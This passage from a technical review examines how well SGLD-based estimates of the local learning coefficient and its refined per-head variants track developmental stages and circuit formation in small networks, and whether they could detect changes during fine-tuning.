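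However, the formula gives the lowest LLC among all the perfect solutions, and the tested solution could have a higher one. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this uncertainty by constructing solutions whose own LLC they could calculate. They tested five samplers on highly degenerate solutions in networks of up to about 100 million weights, and on more typical solutions in networks of up to about 10,000. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but with plain SGLD, a significant fraction of runs diverged at the step sizes that gave accurate averages. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between runs.

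The errors also depended on the kind of solution. Plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at typical solutions but consistently low ones at highly degenerate solutions, while the RMSProp version gave estimates that were too high at typical solutions. If training moves a network from one kind of solution to the other, the error changes too, so the estimated change in the LLC will be too large or too small.

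These results only partly carry over to fine-tuned language models. In deep linear networks, every constrained direction adds a full 1/2 to the coefficient, as Hitchcock and Hoogland point out, so the tests never include a loosely constrained weight like the one in $L = w^4$. The larger tests by Lau and colleagues used a million examples, giving an $n\beta$ of about 72,000, whereas studies of transformers have used values as low as 30. There is also no general proof that SGLD works here. The known guarantees assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows away from a solution, and deep linear networks with more than one layer already exceed it.

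Hitchcock and Hoogland also compared samplers on a language model with four attention-only layers as it trained from scratch. They estimated the LLC of individual heads by restricting the sampling to one head's weights at a time. The RMSProp version of SGLD gave consistent curves, but plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version failed conspicuously, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number. The true values for this model are unknown, so the comparison shows that the RMSProp version is more stable but not whether its estimates are accurate.

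### Calibration and its cost

The quadratic case also shows how the step size distorts the estimate. If the localization is weak, a direction with curvature $\mu$ contributes $1/(2-s)$ instead of 1/2, where $s = \tfrac12\epsilon\,n\beta\mu$. The contribution grows without limit as $s$ approaches 2, and beyond that point the chain diverges. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, confirmed the effect on $L = w^2$. The formula predicts 0.526 at $s = 0.1$ and 0.556 at $s = 0.2$, and the sampler gave 0.528 and 0.555. Sharpening therefore distorts the estimate in a second way, because it raises $s$ when the step size is fixed. If the curvature triples, a direction with $s = 0.2$ moves to $s = 0.6$, and its contribution rises from 0.56 to 0.71.

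A step size that is too small makes the estimate too low, because the chain stops before it has explored the neighbourhood. Lau and colleagues recommend checking how often a Metropolis-adjusted sampler would accept the moves, and aiming for an average acceptance rate of 90 to 95%. A lower rate means the steps are too large.

The more common check is a sweep over step sizes. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) describe one in full in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained transformers with 2.65 million weights from scratch to infer a linear function from examples in the input. On a few training runs and checkpoints, they estimated the LLC for many combinations of $\epsilon$ and $n\beta$ and looked for a plateau, a range of step sizes over which the estimate hardly changes. Within that range they chose the largest workable $n\beta$,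 to get as close as possible to the theoretical value, and then the largest step size, to keep the chains short. They settled on $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 0.01$. This $n\beta$ equals $n/\log n$ for only about 150 examples.

Each estimate used eight chains of 4,000 steps, with the first 2,500 steps of each chain discarded. Sampling took on the order of one TPU-hour (an hour on one of Google's AI chips) per training run, in addition to three or four for the training itself. In fine-tuning, sampling would take more compute relative to training. At 32,000 gradient steps per estimate, 200 checkpoints would need 6.4 million steps, while the fine-tuning run might have only a few thousand.

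The chains had not always settled even then. Carroll and colleagues applied a standard convergence test, which compares the start of a chain with its end, and most chains failed it badly. They judged the test too sensitive to tiny trends and measured the size of the drift instead. The drift was below 1% of the mean for 16 of the 25 checkpoints they examined and below 2% for 22. That much drift seems acceptable for a model trained from scratch, where the LLC changes a great deal. If fine-tuning changed the estimate by only a few per cent, the same drift could hide the change or be mistaken for it.

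### Checkpoints that are not minima

The estimator subtracts the loss at the checkpoint as if the checkpoint were a minimum, which in the middle of training it usually is not. If the nearby minimum lies below the checkpoint by an amount $D$ and the localization is weak, the quadratic case gives

$$\hat\lambda \approx \lambda - n\beta D.$$

With $n\beta = 30$, a minimum whose loss is 0.05 below the checkpoint's lowers the estimate by 1.5, which is the full LLC of the three-direction example. A larger gap would make the estimate in that example negative. An exact LLC is never negative, because the volume cannot grow as the tolerance shrinks.

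Cai works out the extreme case of a pure slope with gradient $g$ and no curvature, for which the estimate is $-(n\beta)^2\lVert g\rVert^2/\gamma$. With $n\beta = 30$, $\gamma = 1$ and a gradient of length 0.1, this is $-9$. Stronger localization makes the number smaller but doesn't necessarily fix its sign. When the localization is very strong, the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{n\beta}{\gamma}\left(\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\,H - n\beta\lVert g\rVert^2\right),$$

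where $\mathrm{tr}\,H$ is the trace of the Hessian. The sign then depends on $n\beta$ and not on $\gamma$.

Cai trained five small networks from scratch to recognize handwritten digits. Their estimates averaged $-3{,}161$ after the first epoch (one full pass through the data) and turned positive only after the eighth. At least part of this rise comes from the networks approaching a minimum, not from the data constraining more directions. In fine-tuning, the pretrained weights are also usually not at a minimum of the loss on the new data, so $D$ is large at first and shrinks as the model learns. The estimate on the new data could therefore rise early in fine-tuning even if the model's mechanisms did not change.

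Negative values can also occur at a local minimum if the chain crosses into another region where the loss is lower. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), which concerns networks trained to satisfy physical equations, treats a negative estimate as proof that the checkpoint was not a true minimum. Lau and colleagues allow for both explanations. To keep the chain from escaping, they suggest smaller steps, a shorter chain or a stronger pull back to the checkpoint. The first two risk leaving the neighbourhood unexplored, and the last makes the estimate less sensitive to the shape of the loss. Negative values are easy to notice, but if a chain finds only slightly lower losses, the estimate stays positive but is too low, and the LLC appears to fall on the curve.

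One way to avoid the subtraction is to use the spread of the losses instead of their average. For large $n\beta$, the variance of the loss over the draws, multiplied by $(n\beta)^2$, also approaches the LLC, and it requires no reference value. Cai adapted this method to batch losses by measuring the noise between batches and subtracting it. A slope still distorts the result, but upward. On the digit networks, the choice of method changed the shape of the curve:

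| Estimate | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss minus loss at the checkpoint (the usual estimator) | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Average loss minus lowest loss on the chain | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Variance of the loss, corrected for batch noise | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

The usual estimate rises throughout, the version with the lowest loss falls throughout, and the variance falls until between epochs 37 and 49 and then rises again. Cai doesn't present the three as interchangeable, and they need to agree only at a minimum of the loss and in the limit of large $n\beta$. But dating a change from these curves would give a turning point near epoch 40 for the variance and none for the other two.

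### One setting for every checkpoint

Researchers usually calibrate the estimator once and keep the same settings for a whole training run, because estimates made with different settings are not comparable. But the best settings depend on the shape of the loss, which changes during training. Carroll and colleagues call their choice a compromise and accept that the estimates at some checkpoints may not have converged. In experiments with ResNet18, an image classifier, Lau and colleagues also used one setting for every checkpoint within a set of experiments. They removed negative and divergent estimates by hand, but these were too rare to change their average curves. A detector for a single fine-tuning run has no such averages, and a fixed setting may fail at the checkpoints where the loss surface has just changed.

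### Is the ordering enough?

Practitioners reply that they need only the order of the estimates, not their absolute values. For ResNet18, whose true LLC is unknown, Lau and colleagues compare only models that differ in one respect. A higher learning rate, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy, consistently across five repetitions. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested the ordering directly by counting how many pairs of deep linear networks each sampler ranked correctly. The RMSProp version of SGLD again did well over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD.

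This reply works if the error is about the same at every checkpoint, but the known distortions vary with curvature, slope and degeneracy, all of which can change during training. The quadratic formula can even rank two LLCs in the wrong order. With $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 1$, the example with curvatures 10, 0.1 and 0.001 has an estimate of 0.89 and an exact LLC of 1.5. A network with two directions of curvature 10 and a third along which the loss is constant has a higher estimate, 1.00, but a lower exact LLC, 1. Random deep linear networks can differ far more from each other than neighbouring checkpoints of a fine-tuning run do, so the sampler's success in ranking them is weak evidence that it can rank those checkpoints.

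A better check is to repeat the estimate at several localization strengths, which Cai recommends for finding features that persist across scales. The quadratic formula can help interpret the results, because in it the estimate depends only on the curvatures and the ratio $n\beta/\gamma$. If every curvature triples, the curve of the estimate against this ratio keeps its shape and shifts sideways by a factor of three. If the data constrain an additional direction, the curve levels off at a higher value. The check cannot always separate these two cases, because real fine-tuning will sharpen some directions more than others, and chains with weak localization may escape before the curve levels off. It also multiplies the compute needed for sampling by the number of strengths.

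## Which training stages has the coefficient marked in small models?

Despite the estimator's errors, LLC curves from small networks often have a shape that recurs across training runs. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues compared such curves with changes inside two transformers that they trained from scratch, in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025). One is a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. About 16% of its 3.36 million weights are in the attention heads, and most of the rest convert tokens into vectors and back. The other model has 51,717 weights, includes MLPs, and learned to solve small regression problems.

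### Drawing the boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues divide training wherever the LLC curve is flat, which can be a peak, a trough or a pause. The idea comes from the free energy picture, in which a learner sits near one solution for a while and then moves to another. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the LLC at each checkpoint, with the same random noise and the same batches every time, so that the curve is less jagged.
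2. Smooth the curve with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for fitting a curve to noisy points.
3. Compute the slope of the smoothed curve against the logarithm of the training step.
4. Place a boundary where the slope crosses zero, or where its absolute value has a local minimum below a chosen tolerance.

A boundary between stages may depend on the tolerance if the LLC only pauses there and then continues in the same direction, because the slope may never quite reach zero. The LLC pauses in this way at two of the four boundaries in each of the two models. At the other two, it changes direction.

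The logarithm also affects what counts as a plateau. Since $d\hat\lambda/d\log t = t\,d\hat\lambda/dt$, an LLC that rises by 1 every 1,000 steps has a slope against $\log t$ of 1 at step 1,000 and 40 at step 40,000. The same drift could therefore pass for a plateau early in training but not later. Hoogland and colleagues use the logarithm because the LLC changes less as training goes on. It is less clear what to do in fine-tuning. Counting from the first fine-tuning step stretches out the beginning of the run, but if the count continues from 500,000 steps of pretraining, 2,000 steps of fine-tuning cover so little of the logarithmic scale that it is practically linear.

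Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries also depend on the checkpoint spacing and the amount of smoothing. Once all these choices are fixed, the procedure requires no further judgement.

### Five stages in a language model

The language model trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The procedure divided this run into five stages:

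| Stage | Steps | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | What formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predictions from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Use of position; common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |

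The last column draws on a separate measure that Hoogland and colleagues tracked for each change. Around step 900, the model's predictions came closest to matching how often one token follows another in the data. Setting the model's position vectors to zero barely affected the loss before then, but clearly raised it afterwards. During LM2, the model improved much more on common three- and four-token sequences than on ordinary text of the same length.

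Tests for the induction circuit used sequences of random tokens. Two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token during LM3 and LM4. During LM4, two second-layer heads began to attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token. The model's loss on the 500th token of a text then fell relative to its loss on the 50th, as it should if the model is learning to use earlier context.

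The circuit has no single date, though. Its two kinds of head form in different stages, and the connection between them begins before either. Hoogland and colleagues measured this connection with a composition score,

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}\,W_{OV}\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert},$$

where $W_{OV}$ describes what a first-layer head writes to the residual stream and $W_{QK}$ describes what a second-layer head looks for when it assigns attention. The norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A high score means that the second head reads from the directions to which the first head writes. For the future induction heads, the score started to rise near step 900, more than 7,000 steps before the stage in which their attention patterns changed. The LLC curve has a boundary at step 900, but that is also where the model finished learning which token tends to follow which.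 Someone who saw only the curve would have no reason to suspect that a circuit had started to form.

The LLC also fell slightly, by 1.57, during LM3, while the previous-token heads were forming, so a new mechanism does not always raise it. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may be responsible but did not investigate further. A fall that small could be noise in a single run, but they repeated the training with five different seeds (random starting weights and batch orders) and found stages LM1 to LM4 every time. Late training was less consistent, with LM5 splitting into further stages in three of the five runs. The repeats show that the shape of the curve is reproducible, but the match with particular mechanisms comes from the original run.

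LM5 is hard to interpret. It takes up two thirds of training, and the loss falls almost as much as in LM4, yet none of the measures changes significantly. The model might have been strengthening what it already had, which would fit the nearly flat LLC. It might also have developed something that neither the LLC nor the other measures detected.

A one-layer version of the model is a useful comparison because a single layer cannot form the two-layer induction circuit. Both models finished learning which token follows which, and started using position, at step 900. In the one-layer model, however, this was the second boundary on the LLC curve, and it came after a fall in the LLC between steps 400 and 900 that Hoogland and colleagues did not explain. The same change in behaviour can therefore follow a rise in the LLC in one model and a fall in another.

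### Two reservations about the match

Hoogland and colleagues first drew the stage boundaries and then searched for changes that coincided with them. The induction circuit is still good evidence, because Olsson and colleagues had already described it and how to measure it. The other matches are weaker evidence, since a model changes in many ways during training and a long enough search will find some change near most boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues also did not start from a list of known changes and check whether each had a boundary nearby, which would have revealed any changes the coefficient missed.

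The other concern is that the sampler settings leave the estimate sensitive to sharpening. For the language model, the localization strength was $\gamma = 100$ and the effective sample size was $n\beta = 21.7$. In the quadratic case, these set the threshold for counting a direction at a curvature of about 4.6. The five changes in the table add up to about 58, whereas a model with 3.36 million fully constrained weights would have an LLC of 1.68 million. The curve therefore reflects a small, sharply curved part of the loss surface, and some of its rise could be sharpening. Comparing the curve with the Hessian would help show how much, but Hoogland and colleagues made that comparison only for the regression model.

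Both reservations are stronger for fine-tuning, where the changes are likely to be smaller and nobody may know what to look for. Estimating the LLC also takes considerable compute. It took about 200 GPU-hours across the language model's checkpoints, compared with six to train the model, although the repeat runs used fewer chains and needed only about two TPU-hours each.

### When the loss hardly moves

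In the regression task, each sequence has a hidden vector $t$ of four numbers. The model sees inputs $x$, each followed by an output $y = t^\top x + \text{noise}$, and has to predict the output for the next input. The hidden vector changes from sequence to sequence, so the model has to infer it from the examples, of which there are at most eight. The procedure again found five stages:

| Stage | Steps | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | What changed |
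|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns to predict about zero for every input |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The shrinking spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing identified |

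If a model doesn't use the examples, its best prediction is zero, because the hidden vectors average to zero. The language model went through a similar stage when it predicted from the current token alone.

LR3 and LR4 are more relevant to fine-tuning than the first two stages. During these stages, the LLC fell by 56 while the loss improved by only 0.12, and a large share of the weights in the final normalization layer went to zero. These weights scale each dimension of the residual stream before the model computes its output, so the output came to depend on only a handful of dimensions. Weights that act on the other dimensions no longer matter. In general, if a matrix stops using one of its output dimensions and the next matrix has 64 outputs, 64 weights in the next matrix become irrelevant and the LLC falls by 32.

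Hoogland and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation. Many weights became small without reaching zero, and there may be other causes. They also point out that such a collapse can leave the function the network computes unchanged, so a falling LLC need not mean reorganization. In this model, predictions for large inputs did get worse, but one could not have told that from the LLC alone.

Some changes in behaviour also did not show up in the LLC curve. Between steps 1,000 and 4,000, the model's predictions shrank sharply for inputs drawn at unusual scales. By about step 23,000, the model had recovered on moderately large inputs. Both changes fall inside LR2, where the LLC curve has no boundary. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes, such as learning to use context, to visibly affect the LLC of a whole model. LLC curves for single attention heads in the same language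 model show more detail.

The regression model gives good evidence that the LLC estimate contains information that the loss and the overall curvature lack, at least in a network of this size and with the weaker localization used here ($\gamma = 13.3$ and $n\beta = 66.7$). The loss curve clearly shows the first two of the four boundaries, while the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian showed only one. From about step 20,000 these curvature measures fell while the LLC was still rising, and from about step 120,000 they rose while the LLC was falling. All five seeds gave the same stages with very little variation.

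### A general solution gives way to a specialized one

A newly formed circuit is not the same as one mechanism replacing another. The closest case in training from scratch comes from Carroll and colleagues, who used the same kind of regression task but drew the hidden vectors from a fixed list of $M$. There are then two good ways to estimate the hidden vector. Ridge regression works for any vector:

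$$\hat t = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top Y,$$

where $X$ and $Y$ hold the examples and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The specialized solution instead averages the vectors on the list, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

$$\hat t = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m t_m, \qquad p_m \propto \exp\Bigl(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - t_m^\top x_j)^2\Bigr).$$

The specialized solution is more accurate on the training data but fails on vectors that are not on the list.

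The solution the transformers learned depended on $M$. With only a few vectors, they learned the specialized solution directly. With 362 or more, they approached ridge regression and stayed close to it. With 16 to 128, they first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. Carroll and colleagues dated this change by the model's loss on new vectors, which fell and then rose. The loss was lowest at step 2,570 for 16 vectors and at step 14,700 for 128, out of 150,000 steps.

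They explain this with the trade-off in the free energy formula. If the specialized solution has a lower loss but a higher LLC, a learner should use ridge regression at first and switch later. To check the premise, they estimated the LLC of fully trained models. The LLC of the specialized models rose with $M$ and passed that of ridge regression at about the values of $M$ where models began passing through ridge regression during training. Unexpectedly, the LLC of the specialized models stopped rising when $M$ exceeded 32 vectors, which may mean that these models only approximated the specialized solution. The theory also implies that every model should eventually leave ridge regression, but those with long lists did not do so within the run.

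The results support the trade-off better than they support the LLC as a detector. The comparison is between end points, and the date comes from a test on new vectors. That test requires knowing what the general solution can do that the specialized one cannot. Also, for values of $M$ near the point where the two LLCs cross, one solution could replace the other with almost no change in the LLC.

Carroll and colleagues identified the two solutions by their predictions, mostly on the training tasks, so we don't know whether the second solution used different attention heads. The change still resembles fine-tuning fairly closely, because fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks may also replace a general ability with a specialized one. But fine-tuning changes the data partway through training, whereas here the model replaced its first solution while the data stayed the same.

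### Grokking

Grokking is delayed learning in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later gets new examples right. The training loss is already close to zero by then, so grokking is a good test of whether the LLC can show changes that the loss does not. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* presents LLC curves, averaged over 100 seeds, for two-layer networks learning addition modulo 53. The LLC rose to a peak after the networks had memorized the training set, then declined as their accuracy on new examples climbed. The LLC estimate used only training data, so it tracked an improvement that training accuracy did not show.

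The trace of the Hessian marked the transition nearly as well as the LLC. It also peaked before the networks generalized and fell along with the LLC. The two diverged only afterwards, when the LLC kept falling and the trace began to rise. Unlike in the regression transformer, the LLC had no obvious advantage over the trace for dating the transition.

The proposed interpretation is that training moves from a memorizing solution with a high LLC to a generalizing one with a lower LLC. The evidence for this fall is the measured curve, because the formulas the study derives for the two solutions do not establish this order. For numbers modulo $p$ and a hidden layer of $K$ units, the memorizing solution has an LLC of at most $\tfrac12 pK$, and a generic generalizing solution has an LLC of $\tfrac12 K(3p-1)$. With $p = 53$ and $K = 1{,}024$, as in the experiment, these come to 27,136 and 80,896,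 which is the reverse order. However, the formulas are not really comparable, because the first treats one of the two layers as fixed. A generalizing solution would also have a lower LLC if it used fewer distinct hidden units, but it could use at most 343 of the 1,024 to get below the bound for memorizing.

That curve is an average, but someone monitoring a single fine-tuning run would have only one noisy curve. The shift from memorizing to generalizing is also a bigger change than most fine-tuning is likely to cause.

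### Changes of policy in a gridworld

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of example answers. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning. The extension requires conditions that hold, for example, when actions have predictable results and the model can represent an optimal policy. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the best possible average reward and the average reward the model achieves.

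They tested the idea on a small image-processing network that controls a mouse in an 11 by 11 grid. The mouse has to reach a piece of cheese, which is always in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and can be anywhere in the rest. Training typically passed through three policies:

| Policy | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Move up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| Head for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
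| Go straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The averages cover 25 networks trained from scratch. The LLC estimate rose rapidly at each change of policy, just as the regret dropped, but the size of the weights increased steadily.

Elliott and colleagues could date the changes without the LLC, which is a strength of this experiment. The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so they computed the network's policy in every one and measured its distance from each of the three policies. They then used a fixed cutoff to determine when a phase began. Moving the cutoff within a reasonable range changed the timing only moderately.

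On the training distribution, however, the regret curve already shows the transitions, so the LLC is not needed to find them. A more demanding test used only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the second and third policies both have zero regret. The LLC estimate still often spiked or changed slope suddenly when the network switched between them. Such a result would be valuable in fine-tuning, where a model may change in ways that the available test data do not expose. But the estimates were much noisier and varied more between seeds than on the training distribution.

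The LLC also drifted downward in every run after the network had reached the third policy, although the network's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret the drift as a sign that the network came to represent the same policy in simpler ways during training. The drift resembles the fall during LR3 and LR4 and raises the same difficulty. They analysed only the policy, so it is unknown which parts of the network changed at the transitions.

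### Correlation and cause

An earlier version of the transformer study had "Drives" in its title where the published version has "and". The change is appropriate because in all of these experiments the LLC or its estimate varies along with a known change in the network, but none of them shows that a change in degeneracy causes a mechanism to form, or the reverse. Hoogland and colleagues say that establishing a causal link would require theoretical progress on how gradient descent relates to Bayesian learning. Carroll and colleagues come closest to an intervention, because they varied the length of the list and saw the course of training change. But a longer list also narrows the gap in loss between the two solutions, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the LLC from the effect of the loss.

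A detector needs only a correlation that holds up in runs where nobody knows the answer beforehand, not a causal link. The evidence so far lacks the count of false alarms, misses and delays needed to show this. Hoogland and colleagues used a fixed rule to find boundaries on the LLC curve but searched freely for events to match them. Elliott and colleagues dated the events by a fixed rule but had no rule for picking change points from the LLC curve. Applying both kinds of rule to the same runs would properly test whether the curve marks the events, and the runs wouldn't need to start from random weights.

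## What do the versions for single heads and chosen data add?

A change in the LLC of a whole model does not show which part of the network changed, or for which inputs. The refined LLC (rLLC) restricts the measurement to one component, one dataset, or both. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* and computed it for every attention head of the two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages LM1 to LM5. (This Wang group is not the one that tracked circuits between LoRA checkpoints.) The evidence again comes from networks trained from scratch, not fine-tuned ones.

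### Fixing some weights and choosing the data

Split the weights at a checkpoint into $v^*$, the weights of one component, and $u^*$, all the others. Let $L'$ be the loss on the chosen data. The rLLC is the exponent that governs how fast the volume

$$V_C(\epsilon) = \mathrm{Vol}\{\,v \in B : L'(u^*,v) - L'(u^*,v^*) \le \epsilon\,\}$$

shrinks as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. Only the component's weights vary. If $L'$ is the loss on the training data, the rLLC is weight-refined. If the component is the whole network and the data differ from the training data, it is data-refined.

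The estimator needs two changes:

1. Project each SGLD update onto the component's weights, so that all the others stay at $u^*$.
2. Compute the gradients, and the losses that go into the average, on the chosen data.

The draws then come from a localized posterior over $v$ alone, so each component needs its own sampling run. Wang and colleagues used $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 200$. For a quadratic loss, these settings put the threshold for counting a direction at a curvature of about 6.7. They discarded no burn-in steps, but this probably matters little, because the pull toward the checkpoint is strong enough that a chain on a quadratic loss settles within about ten of its 200 steps.

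The values for single components do not add up to the value for the whole model. For $L = (u+v)^2$, each weight has an rLLC of 1/2 when the other is fixed, but the LLC of the two together is also 1/2, because a change in one can cancel a change in the other. Two heads that could compensate for each other may therefore both look tightly constrained.

### Heads that start alike and separate

To classify the sixteen heads without using the rLLC, Wang and colleagues ablated each head and collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. They then checked which patterns these tokens followed. They found two previous-token heads, two induction heads and one head that attends to the current token. They called the other eleven multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps, such as "prevent ... from".

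The heads' rLLC curves were similar early in training and then diverged, and heads of the same type had curves of similar shape. A standard clustering algorithm largely recovered the types from the curves alone. In the second layer, the heads that had memorized more multigrams ended with higher rLLCs than the induction heads and a head that matches brackets. This fits the idea that a general copying rule takes less information to specify than a long list of sequences. The lookup-table example by Lau and colleagues shows that this relation is not a general law, but it held in this network.

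The clusters match the head types more cleanly in the second layer than in the first, where dividing the heads into two clusters put one multigram head with the previous-token and current-token heads. Wang and colleagues also chose the number of clusters by eye, because the usual measures of cluster quality did not help with only eight curves per layer.

The paper adds that the heads could not have been grouped confidently from the final values of the coefficient alone. This is a problem for fine-tuning, because the heads of a pretrained model have already specialized, so their curves will not start out alike. The more modest observation that heads with different functions respond differently as training continues might carry over.

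### Two induction heads, two dates

Code repeats variable names and syntax, so induction heads should matter more on code than on ordinary text, and heads that store English phrases should matter less. The rLLCs on a dataset of code from GitHub confirmed both expectations. The two induction heads, heads 6 and 7 of the second layer, had nearly identical rLLCs on the general training data at the end of training, but head 6 had a clearly higher value on code. Ablation supported this distinction, since the model's predictions that suffered most without head 6 involved more punctuation and special characters.

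The two heads also developed at different times. On code, the rLLC of head 7 peaked several thousand steps before that of head 6. To check this, Wang and colleagues ablated one induction head, so that any gain from induction had to come from the other. They again tracked the model's use of earlier context by the difference in loss between the 500th and 50th tokens. With head 7 ablated, this difference dropped around the time head 6's rLLC peaked, and with head 6 ablated, it dropped around the time head 7's rLLC peaked.

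Of the small-model experiments, this one comes closest to the test a detector needs, because a causal measurement dates each head separately. It also distinguishes two events that the whole-model analysis puts in a single stage, LM4. But it comes from one training run, and Wang and colleagues did not decide beforehand which feature of the curve would count as the date. They refer to both inflection points and peaks, which occur at different steps.

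### The multigram circuit

In the same model, one head also took over from another, which counts as reorganization under the definition used for fine-tuning. At step 8,500, a first-layer head helped predict "ago" in phrases like "years ago". By step 50,000, a second-layer head that had shown no earlier involvement did this instead, and the first-layer head only completed words such as "Santiago".

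Wang and colleagues found a broader shift of this kind using an unusual choice of data. They trained a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple multigrams, and defined the loss as the average divergence between its predictions and those of the two-layer model. Early in training, the heads' rLLCs with this loss were close to their ordinary rLLCs. From around LM3 they were lower, particularly in the first-layer multigram heads. This was surprising because ablation indicated that those heads were mainly involved in multigrams throughout training.

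The proposed explanation was that the first-layer heads had begun to give up simple multigrams of their own and pass information to second-layer heads, which could then predict more complex ones. Three further measurements supported it:

- One first-layer head had helped predict words such as "transactions" at step 8,500, but by the end it mainly affected closing brackets, like a particular second-layer head.
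- Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the first-layer multigram heads with its average, but only in the input to that second-layer head. On nested brackets, this began to raise the loss at about the time the rLLCs had suggested. On unnested brackets, it had an effect during LM4 but little by the end of training.
- During LM4, the composition scores between the two groups of heads rose together.

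They call this the multigram circuit. In this case the rLLC pointed to a set of heads, a kind of data and a rough time, and interventions then confirmed the finding. But the dates are only as precise as the stages, which last thousands of steps, so one cannot calculate a lead or lag.

The pretrained model could serve as a similar reference in fine-tuning. When fine-tuning starts, the model matches this reference exactly, so the divergence is zero and the checkpoint is a true minimum. A later fall in a head's rLLC for this target might mean the head had become less important for the old behaviour, though this use would need its own test.

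### Ablation, curvature and other seeds

Ablation is the obvious alternative, since it also gives a number for every head, checkpoint and dataset without requiring a hypothesis about the mechanism, and it usually takes less compute. When Wang and colleagues plotted ablation effects over training, the curves distinguished the previous-token heads, the current-token head and one of the induction heads. The other induction head, head 6, stood out more clearly in the rLLC, but ablation was better at singling out a first-layer head that initially attended to spaces. Wang and colleagues consider the methods complementary, which seems fair, but the comparison gives no reason to prefer the rLLC if one could use only one method.

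The rLLC did better than measures of curvature. The Hessian trace of single heads partly separated the head types, but its curves were noisy, and one could easily have grouped head 6 with the multigram heads. On code, the trace was too noisy to interpret. The trace for the whole model did not show the boundary between LM2 and LM3. The trace of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how fast predictions change as weights move, gave a similar but noisier curve. Estimates of the Hessian's rank were inconclusive, partly because they depended on an arbitrary cutoff. However, the trace needed much less tuning than the rLLC.

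Three additional training runs gave similar rLLC curves, and clusters fitted to the first run mostly fit the others too. Two of the four runs had only one induction head and one previous-token head. In some runs the whole-model LLC never fell during LM3, although Hoogland and colleagues had found that stage in all five of their repeats. The rLLCs of the multigram heads started to decline after LM2 in every run, so the curves for single heads were more consistent across these runs than the curve for the whole model.

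Wang and colleagues acknowledge the estimator's limits, including that checkpoints may not be minima, and rely on the estimates being in the right order. The dates also depend on the sampler's settings. When they computed data-refined LLCs for the whole model, the fall in LM3 ran from step 5,500 to 8,000 on some datasets, instead of 6,500 to 8,500 as in the original analysis. They attribute the shift mainly to a slight increase in $n\beta$, not to the data. An error of up to 1,000 steps matters little in a run of 50,000, but it could be half the length of a short fine-tuning run.

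### Susceptibilities

Comparing a head's rLLC on many datasets takes a separate sampling run for each one. A related quantity, the susceptibility, can be estimated for all of them from one set of draws. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted it from physics, where it describes how a material responds to a weak external field. In the adapted version, a small change in the data takes the place of the field.

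Suppose a fraction $h$ of the training data comes from a different source, such as legal text. The loss becomes $L + h\,\Delta L$, where $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the original data. Let $\phi(w)$ be any quantity that depends on the weights, and let $\langle\phi\rangle_h$ be its average over the localized posterior:

$$\langle\phi\rangle_h = \frac{\int \phi\, e^{-n\beta(L + h\Delta L)}\,\pi\,dw}{\int e^{-n\beta(L + h\Delta L)}\,\pi\,dw},$$

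where $\pi$ is the factor that penalizes distance from the checkpoint. Now differentiate at $h = 0$. The numerator contributes $-n\beta\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle$ and the denominator contributes $+n\beta\langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle$. Dividing by $n\beta$ gives the susceptibility:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\frac{\partial\langle\phi\rangle_h}{\partial h}\Big|_{h=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \Delta L).$$

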